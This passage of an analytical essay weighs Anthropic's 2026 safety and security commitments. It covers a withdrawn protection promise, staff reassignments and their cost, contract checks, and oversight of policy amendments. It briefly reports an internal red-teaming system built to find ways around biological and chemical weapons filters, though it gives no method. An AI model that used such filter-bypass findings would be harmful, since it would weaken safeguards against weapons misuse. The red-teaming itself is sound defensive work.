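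The November delay also shows what the old promise might have done. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The judgements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other where Anthropic's research is heading.

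The 2025 policy called for protection against states before Anthropic trained any model that crossed a similar threshold. Anthropic withdrew that promise less than nine months before it announced that it had met the new threshold. The two definitions differ, so the old promise might not have applied on the same day, but it would probably have applied soon.

Anthropic has accepted slower development to improve safety and security. Fortune (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. In November it moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that train and run its models to safety and security projects, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale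 research, which Amodei expects to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

If the two groups don't overlap and each person costs an assumed $400,000 a year, together they cost about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.15 percent of annual revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. The products and research they would otherwise have worked on are probably worth much more.

The April move came two months after Anthropic published its Roadmap with security among the goals. That timing is consistent with the Roadmap acting as a forcing function, but also with an ordinary fear of being hacked. The evidence from another goal, on misuse, is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that would match or beat all the outside participants in its reward programme at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety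 Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with outsiders' findings on its biological filters. The goal may have hurried the work, or it may have been easier than Anthropic expected when it expressed "moderate confidence" in February.

Anthropic's policy requires the company's Responsible Scaling Officer to check major contracts against it, so Anthropic has a procedure for turning business down. No contract is publicly known to have failed this check. In the closest security case, Anthropic went ahead with a deal, adding Microsoft as a host for Claude while Habryka was privately questioning whether its existing cloud partners met ASL-3.

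Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The best-known example is its refusal of the Pentagon's demands over military uses of Claude in early 2026, which did not concern the protection of model weights. Atlas Daily, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. A refusal can therefore be both principled and good publicity, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gave up.

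Outsiders would learn most from an amendment that the board or the Trust rejected, but they are unlikely to hear of one because Anthropic's changelog lists only adopted changes. In the nearest public example, Anthropic refused to meet its ASL-4 promise by filling the tier with easy requirements, but then withdrew the promise. Anthropic could publish how many proposed changes the Trust had opposed, and what happened to each, without revealing anything useful to a thief. It has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. If that access included the board's discussions of the policy, the evaluators could report whether anyone had ever successfully argued against weakening it.
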